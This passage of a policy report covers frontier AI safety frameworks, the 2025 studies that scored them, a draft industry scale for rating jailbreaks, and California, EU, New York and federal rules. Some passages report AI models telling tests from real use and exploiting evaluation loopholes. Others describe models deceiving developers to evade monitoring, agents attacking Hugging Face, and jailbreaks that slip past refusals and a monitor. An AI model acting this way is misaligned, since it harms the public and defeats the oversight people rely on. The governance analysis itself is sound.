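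Google's own framework gave the critics little support. Version 2.0 contained no promise to publish test results, and it required an approved safety case only for the general availability of a model that had reached a critical capability level (CCL).

In April 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". The claim was defensible because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. But if "frontier" means only a company's best model, developers could release a series of slightly weaker models without reports, even though each might be more capable than anything available a year earlier.

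### Whether fixed rules would work better

Critics argue that flexible wording makes a promise meaningless, because a company that decides what is severe, which safeguards are sufficient and whether a release has happened can nearly always conclude that it complied. Fear of liability still pushes drafters towards such wording.

One argument against fixed rules is that they become outdated, and OpenAI's 2023 framework is an example. It allowed a release only if the model scored medium or below with safeguards in place, which OpenAI checked by rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions would score low even if a simple trick could get past the refusals, so a developer could have followed the rule and still released a dangerous model. In its 2025 changelog, OpenAI called the approach "flawed" and replaced it with separate tests of each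 safeguard.

Defenders of flexibility also point out that voluntary rules bind only careful companies. If a company promises to stop, it will lose customers to competitors that made no such promise, and the world may be no safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that static thresholds could disadvantage developers whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Both replies support changing rules openly more than they support writing vague ones. OpenAI could correct its mistake in public because its 2023 rule was specific enough to be shown wrong. Outsiders noticed Anthropic's security change in May 2025 because the rule it changed was also specific. The problem of careless rivals is a better argument for a competitor clause like OpenAI's, with conditions and a public announcement, than for Google's unannounced comparison.

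Neither reply justifies leaving "release" undefined. Identifying the day the public could first use a model requires no new science, and a rule tied to that day would not become obsolete. The rule would slow Google somewhat, because Google would have to finish the report before the launch, but it had already run the tests.

### What remained in 2026

Google kept most of this wording in version 3.1, published in April 2026, including the approval rule for models at a CCL and the "severe" cyber threshold. It still said only that it aimed to tell governments about an unmitigated danger. The exception for low-risk releases depends on whether the risk is acceptable, so labelling a new frontier model "experimental" would not by itself exempt it from assessment before its first external deployment.

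OpenAI kept its 2025 framework and added a second document in May 2026 to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, which suggests that the competitor clause and the instruction to halt at Critical still applied then. Anthropic replaced its 2025 text in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

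## 2025: what counts as best practice, and how the frameworks scored

A developer can call a practice "best" because most of its competitors follow it, because the industry has jointly endorsed it, or because industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long relied on it. These standards can differ greatly in how much they require, so how much a company must do to follow best practice depends on which one it means. For example, every published framework includes safeguards for released models, but none states how large a chance of disaster its developer would accept, which is a routine question in nuclear safety.

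### What most developers do

Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2026). In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements*, METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the text. Eleven include security for the model's weights, and nine say when or how often the company will test its models.

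Only seven cover elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model during a test, as Heron's testers did by giving it better tools and more attempts.

The companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. According to METR's list of threat models, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons, but only six include automated AI research, and only Google's and NVIDIA's include manipulation. The exception is Cohere's framework, which covers malware and illegal discrimination but not weapons of mass destruction.

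METR's method shows whether an element is present, but not how strong it is. METR counts Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, although version 3.0 of Google's framework never mentions a hold.

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) collects ideas from companies, governments and researchers on how to write a good framework, and groups them under risk identification and assessment, mitigation, and governance. It includes both what companies do and what others think they should do, so a practice listed in it isn't necessarily common.

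### What experts and the industry have endorsed

Experts endorsed many of these practices before any framework existed. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what leading labs should do, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with every statement. Ninety-eight percent somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, have third parties audit their models, restrict how people use them, and carry out red-teaming.

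Such broad agreement provides a useful list of ideas, but the respondents didn't have to address the trade-offs that a framework has to settle, such as what a lab should do if an audit would delay a launch by three months.

The companies jointly endorse practices mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Forum's 2024 issue brief described the usual contents of a framework as risk identification and assessment, thresholds, safeguards, pause commitments and governance arrangements. In June 2025 the Forum published a technical report on risk categories and thresholds. Such documents show what rival companies will endorse together, but they don't oblige any member to follow them.

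The Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, open for comment until 21 December 2026, is more concrete. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. The Forum modelled the scale loosely on CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and gives each one four ratings from 0 to 3:

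| Rating | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The technique works for one specific action or target | It works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
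| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum combines these into a final rating from low to critical, giving capability gain the most weight. Suppose one of the twelve attempts that got past Heron's refusals made the model write intrusion tools as good as those it would write with no safeguards, using a prompt that anyone could find online. It would rate 3 for both gain and discovery. If it worked for only one kind of tool and needed an expert to guide it, it would rate 0 for scope and deployment.

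The baseline for capability gain moves as other models improve. If a rival released a model that wrote the same tools for anyone who asked, the gain rating for Heron's jailbreak would drop to 0 even though Heron had not changed. The competitor clauses in the companies' own frameworks follow the same logic, which now appears in a proposed industry standard. Such a rating is useful for deciding which flaw to fix first, because engineers should start with the one that helps attackers most, but it would be a poor test of whether a model is safe, since every model on the market could rate 0 while all of them helped criminals.

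The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet. Tom's Hardware found the draft "strikingly similar" to a scale that Anthropic proposed in July 2026, but had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. If Anthropic did help, the draft would be an example of how one developer's practice can become the industry's.

### What other dangerous industries would require

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, measured the frameworks against a much harder standard. They based its 65 weighted criteria on principles from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

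Under these principles, a company starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. One of the study's examples is less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The company then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable sign that its safeguards work. If the danger measure crosses a set threshold, the safeguard measure must meet its own threshold, and the company must show why meeting it keeps the risk within tolerance.

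Heron's developer measures danger by the number of practice intrusions the model completes, with a threshold of about thirty, but it never set a threshold for its safeguards. Suppose it had promised to keep the success rate of jailbreaks below 1 percent. Twelve of the five hundred attempts (2.4 percent) beat the refusals, and two of those (0.4 percent) also escaped the monitor. Heron would fail if success meant beating the refusals but pass if it meant escaping the monitor too, so the company would have to define the measure before it saw the results.

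No company in the study scored above 10 percent for setting a numerical threshold of this kind for deployment safeguards, and none expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. The study calls its standard "aspirational". A precise tolerance could give false comfort, because nobody has records of AI-assisted attacks comparable to the decades of flight data that airlines can use to estimate the chance of a crash. Still, if a company published even a rough figure, it would be easier to see whether it later accepted more risk.

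### SaferAI's scores

The study, first published in December 2025, covers twelve frameworks and contains 780 judgements. Each judgement is a score from 0 percent, for a practice the framework doesn't mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored risk governance, another scored everything else, and two more checked the results for consistency.

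The four dimensions carry equal weight. "Identification" covers finding risks, "analysis" covers setting tolerances and thresholds, "treatment" covers safeguards and monitoring, and "governance" covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
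| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
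| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Composite of best practices | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The governance results vary most. Only Anthropic scored above 25 percent for an executive risk officer, and only G42, an Emirati developer, scored above 25 percent for a management committee dedicated to risk. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90 percent for a board committee that oversees risk, while nine companies scored 10 percent or less. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. No company fully described a central team to coordinate its risk management, though NVIDIA came closest with 50 percent.

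### How the 54 percent composite works

The composite is the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best practice found for each criterion. The study's four decision-making criteria, which carry equal weight, illustrate the calculation.

| Criterion | Best score | Company with the best score | Google's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named executives own each risk | 75% | Microsoft | 0% |
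| A management committee for risk | 90% | G42 | 0% |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% | Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI | 50% |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 75% | NVIDIA | 0% |
| Average | 79% | | 13% |

G42 scored highest of the real companies on these four criteria, averaging 54 percent. The imaginary composite company reaches 79 percent because it combines G42's committee with Microsoft's risk owners and NVIDIA's safety drills. Decision-making counts for a quarter of the governance score, which is 75 percent for the composite. Averaging that with the composite's scores on the other three dimensions (47, 39 and 54 percent) gives 54 percent overall.

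Each part of the composite comes from a framework that some company has already published, which is strong evidence against the claim that better frameworks are impossible to write. It is weaker evidence that a leading developer could follow every part at once. Sixteen of the 65 best scores belong only to companies outside the five the authors consider leaders in capability, and the authors acknowledge that a company with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to act on them.

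SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. This affects both G42's third place and the composite, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. Without G42, the best score for a management committee would be Meta's 25 percent, and the composite for decision-making would fall from 79 to 63 percent.

### Google's 20 percent

Google DeepMind came fifth overall and tenth on governance. It scored zero on eight of the twenty governance criteria, including risk owners, escalation procedures, a board risk committee and protection for staff who speak up. Stelling and colleagues scored version 3.0 of the framework, which no longer named Google's three councils. Their summary of Google still praises it for having so many governance bodies and lists all three councils, although elsewhere they treat the councils' removal as a reason for a lower score.

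Google did better on technical matters. It tied with OpenAI for the best coverage of known risks. It had the highest score for security targets because it matched its thresholds to RAND's security levels and gave reasons for each match. It did poorly on every criterion that required a firm limit, scoring 10 percent each for defining the risk it would accept, committing to a schedule of tests, and promising to stop if safeguards fell short. Google had specified test intervals in version 1.0 but later dropped them.

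Google ranks one point behind Meta. Under the study's weights, a 90 percent score for a management risk committee would have raised Google's overall result by about 1.4 points, probably enough to pass Meta. The small gap is a reason not to read much into close rankings. The overall score can also hide a serious weakness, since the lack of a named decision-maker lowers it very little.

### Where the standards agree and where they split

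The sources agree that a developer should test for dangerous capabilities, put safeguards on the models it releases, protect their weights and make someone accountable. They agree much less on how firmly the developer should commit to each measure. The table compares METR's counts with the closest scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Practice | Frameworks that include it | Highest score for any company | Google's score |
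|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | 40% | 40% |
| Accountability and governance | 12 | 49% | 12% |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 74% | 25% |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 100% | 10% |
| Conditions for halting | 9 for deployment, 8 for development | 50% | 10% |
| Thorough elicitation | 7 | 90% | 50% |

Thorough elicitation is the rarest practice in the table but one of the best described. The seven companies METR credits with it are the same seven that scored above zero in the SaferAI study. By contrast, every company mentions accountability, but most say little about how it works.

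METR and the SaferAI study judged test schedules by different standards. METR credits OpenAI, Meta and Amazon with saying when they will test, but all three scored zero in the SaferAI study. A promise to test before release meets METR's definition, whereas the SaferAI study required repeated tests at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power. Anthropic promised both and scored 100 percent. The stricter standard is better for models that stay on sale for a year, because outsiders keep finding new ways to get more capability out of them.

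Experts support outside review far more than the frameworks provide for it. Almost every expert in the 2023 survey wanted third-party audits of models. Two years later, no company scored above 25 percent for having outsiders vet its test methods, and all twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a company's safety standards should depend on what its rivals do. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful developer, and its jailbreak scale measures danger relative to whatever else is available. For full marks, SaferAI required a company to justify its safeguards without reference to how much risk other companies accept. The Forum's position is reasonable for a company deciding what it can realistically do alone, but SaferAI's is better for a public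 that wants to know the total risk, which doesn't shrink just because several companies share responsibility for it.

### What a score for a document can miss

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments rather than conduct. A company may have a risk committee, an audit team and a whistleblowing policy without mentioning them in its framework. Google's framework, for instance, does not mention its Launch Review forum. Stelling and colleagues argue that these practices belong in the public text because outsiders cannot hold a company to arrangements it does not disclose.

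A score can also overstate what a developer does in practice. xAI scored 75 percent for its commitment to report risks publicly, yet it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and according to the study, Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August.

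The scores also don't show whether a practice works. A company can earn credit for defining a threshold but set it so high that no model reaches it in time. Tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a company could follow an excellent testing plan and still miss a dangerous ability.

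The study scored Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google's version 3.0, which the companies replaced between February and April 2026. The revised paper discusses Anthropic's new policy but does not update the company's score.

### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The evidence included test results, safety incidents and survey responses from five of the companies, including Google DeepMind.

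| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google's 2.01 was barely enough for a C. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the previous edition, which appeared in the same month as SaferAI's study and gave Meta, DeepSeek and xAI some of the worst grades possible.

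The index has its own bias. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Another is whether the company took part in the institute's survey. A company could manage its risks well and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics, although neither indicator counts towards the grade for safety frameworks.

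That grade is the most comparable to SaferAI's study because the reviewers considered the same four subjects of identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, in the same order. Google is slightly ahead of Meta in the index but slightly behind it in the study. This difference may be partly due to newer documents and to the reviewers' freedom in weighing the evidence.

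The reviewers also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. One reviewer described a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) saw this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

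The Future of Life Institute's main governance recommendation to Google was to establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit, which closely matches the areas where SaferAI scored the company zero. Even with Google's survey answers and updated framework, the institute found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

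## September 2025 to 2026: laws that require a framework

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. It leaves out the yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down completely that SB 1047, a stricter bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, would have required.

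### Who SB 53 covers and what it asks for

A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework. Because affiliates count, Google DeepMind has to include Alphabet's revenue.

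The framework must deal with catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out in an analysis written shortly before the bill passed. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

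- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This is narrower than some voluntary frameworks. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation, for example, mostly concerns harms that fit none of the three. If Google broke a promise about manipulation, it could argue that the promise was not part of the framework the law required, though a court might read the law more broadly.

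The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Six match the usual contents of the voluntary texts: capability thresholds, safeguards, the review before a release or extensive internal use, outside assessors, security for unreleased model weights, and internal governance. The other four are how the developer takes account of national, international and industry standards, updates the framework, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

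The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. So the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, could meet this requirement by writing that it hires outside testers only when its own staff lack the expertise, even though that would be a poor policy.

SB 53 is firmer about timing, requiring a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, so a company would find it hard to argue, as Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a public "experimental"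 release doesn't count.

### Revisions, secrets and incidents

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. This rule addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues about unexplained revisions, but it does not require anyone to approve the justification.

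The 30 days also leave it unclear which framework binds a developer between changing its framework and publishing the change. Suppose Heron's developer drops its promise of outside testing one day, releases Heron without it the next, and publishes the new framework three weeks later. The company would say that it followed the framework in force on the day of release. California could reply that the company must follow its published framework, since the law requires a single document that the developer writes, implements, complies with and publishes. California's reading fits the law's purpose better, but the wording doesn't rule out the company's.

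Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator can therefore check later whether a redaction was justified or was made to hide an embarrassing test result.

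A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, though an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

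- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

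Because of the injury requirement, a developer may not have to report some serious failures. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. As far as is publicly known, the attack injured nobody, so it would have been reportable only if it fitted another category, most plausibly the one for deception.

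### How a promise becomes a possible violation

Under SB 53, a large developer must "comply with" its own framework. The state attorney general can sue if it doesn't, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Before 2026, someone who wanted to enforce a safety promise had to bring a claim under the general law on deception, fraud or negligence, but now the attorney general only has to show that the developer broke its framework.

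Suppose Heron's developer and a rival each release a model without outside testing. Heron's developer had written, "Outside experts will test every model before release." The rival had written, "We use third parties where appropriate." California has a straightforward case against Heron's developer and hardly any case against the rival. Each firm commitment gives a developer another way to break the law, and SB 53 offers no reward for making it. A developer must address all ten subjects, but it can protect itself by addressing them vaguely.

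The law caps the penalty for each violation but does not specify how to count violations, so the total penalty for a broken promise is uncertain. Suppose Heron's developer promised that a committee would review any high-risk internal use, but two hundred engineers used Heron on security systems for ninety days before the committee met. A court might find one violation, because the company missed one review, and limit the penalty to $1 million. It might instead count each day as a violation, which would raise the limit to $90 million. If the company had also announced that it was following its framework, the announcement could be another violation.

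Courts in California have faced this question under the state's older unfair competition law. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over pelvic mesh implants, counting a very large number of misleading communications as separate violations. The precedent is of limited help to the state because that law allows at most $2,500 per violation, and a judge may be more reluctant to multiply a $1 million penalty. Still, the number of violations matters more than the cap, because a single maximum penalty is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and is trivial for Alphabet. The legislature had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million.

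SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about how well they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If Heron's developer said that its monitor caught most attacks because its red team had found that, the statement would probably be exempt even if attackers did better the next month. If executives sincerely believed the claim but nobody had tested the monitor, their good faith alone wouldn't make it exempt. The state doesn't have to show that a consumer relied on the statement, so a developer gains little by arguing that only governments and researchers read frameworks.

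The state will usually learn that a company skipped an internal review only if an insider reports it. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, so a red-teamer on a short contract isn't covered, even though they may know better than anyone how a developer's safeguards failed.

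### The European code

The European Union arrived at frameworks less directly. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention a framework. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, regardless of the developer's revenue.

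The framework comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A developer that follows the code's Safety and Security chapter can rely on it to show that it meets Article 55. Developers that haven't signed have the same legal duties and must show another adequate way of meeting them.

The chapter requires more substance in a framework than SB 53 does. A signatory's framework has to define tiers of systemic risk, justify its criteria for accepting a risk, outline the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when its models will reach tiers they haven't yet reached. It must also assign responsibility for the risks within the company. Every signatory has to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.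 Most of the voluntary frameworks left out harmful manipulation.

The main reader of this framework is a regulator. Signatories give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, within five business days of confirming the framework, and send a separate report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They don't have to publish either document in full, and must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, by contrast, the public can read the framework, but no official has approved it.

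Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing the Act's duties. Breaking a framework is not in itself grounds for a fine, but a signatory that ignored its own framework would lose its easiest proof of compliance and give the Commission a reason to investigate. A company that followed a weak framework could also face enforcement, because the Commission can ask whether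 its safeguards were adequate.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. The version sent to her was much tougher than California's SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text close to California's. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

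| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The developer's approach to ten subjects, with no minimum standard | Close to California's | Risk tiers, acceptance criteria, safeguards, forecasts and allocation of responsibility |
| Publication | Full text online, with redactions | Full text online, with redactions | Unredacted text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
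| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent audits. California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a requirement for audits starting in 2030. An auditor can verify commitments that the attorney general can only read. For example, if a framework says that a committee approves every release, an auditor can ask for the committee's minutes. But if auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, companies with vaguer frameworks will pass more easily.

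CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding of these state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Hochul's amendments and the cuts to SB 53 both fit this pattern.

### California's rules for auditors

California returned to audits on 9 September 2026, when it enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. OpenAI said at about the same time that it would support the bill. Newsom also sped up the implementation of laws that create a register of AI auditors and set standards for them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

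These laws don't appear to require any developer to hire an auditor. On 18 November Newsom released the recommendations of a four-person expert panel, which still called for mandatory independent testing. The panel also wanted the state to license auditors and to revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or expertise. It suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs because they want to keep working with them.

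Other recommendations would undo several compromises in SB 53. They would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and protect contractors and former employees who report dangers. Developers would have to show that they can shut down a model in an emergency, and officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Legislators can introduce bills on these points from 7 December.

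### Federal efforts to override the states

A federal statute can override, or preempt, state law. President Trump has pressed for this since 11 December 2025, when he issued an executive order favouring a "minimally burdensome" national regime and directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to win in court. Mondaq reports that by February 2026 there was no public sign that it had sued over any state's law. In March the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would prevent a "patchwork" of state rules, according to *Trump Administration Issues National AI Policy Framework* (Edwards, 2026).

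In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. In July the two representatives introduced *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Parts of its definition of catastrophic risk match SB 53's almost word for word, including the exclusion of information people could find elsewhere. The bill goes further than California's law on enforcement. A new under secretary of commerce would license outside assessors, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

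Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) attributes this to a Senate aide and lobbyists. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules, because the government already had adequate powers.

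Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own proposals for federal law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic gave members of Congress. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would require safety plans and regular outside reviews. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk, with the same $1 billion and 50-person thresholds that California uses. OpenAI prefers what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states agree on a common approach and Congress then adopts it. Its June blueprint would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

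Both companies have an interest in a single set of rules that resembles the ones they already follow. The idea could still be a good one, since a national law modelled on Illinois's would require audits across the whole country. But a federal law that overrode state laws and copied California's text would drop Illinois's audit requirement while appearing to extend the states' standard nationwide. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and leave states free to exceed it.

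By early December Congress had passed none of these bills and the state laws still stood, so any developer that sells in New York has to plan for the RAISE Act to apply on 1 January. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects them to have difficulty regulating AI, partly because Trump objects to anything that might slow the industry. Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper wants a new select committee on AI, but WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that some incoming committee chairs have not endorsed the idea.

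### Who should write the standard

A developer knows its own models better than any official does, and it can replace an outdated test faster than a legislature can. If a statute had prescribed Heron's forty practice intrusions, the company would have to keep running them until the legislature amended the law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a related case in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for relying on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose guidance is usually voluntary. Cato argues that companies readily adopt such guidance and help NIST keep revising it, which avoids some of the usual problems of regulation.

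Laws that let companies write their own standards are also easier to pass. California enacted SB 53 after SB 1047 failed, and the law, though modest, has produced published frameworks, reporting duties and whistleblower protections. A developer may also promise more than a legislature would have been willing to require, as Anthropic did with its 2023 commitment to pause.

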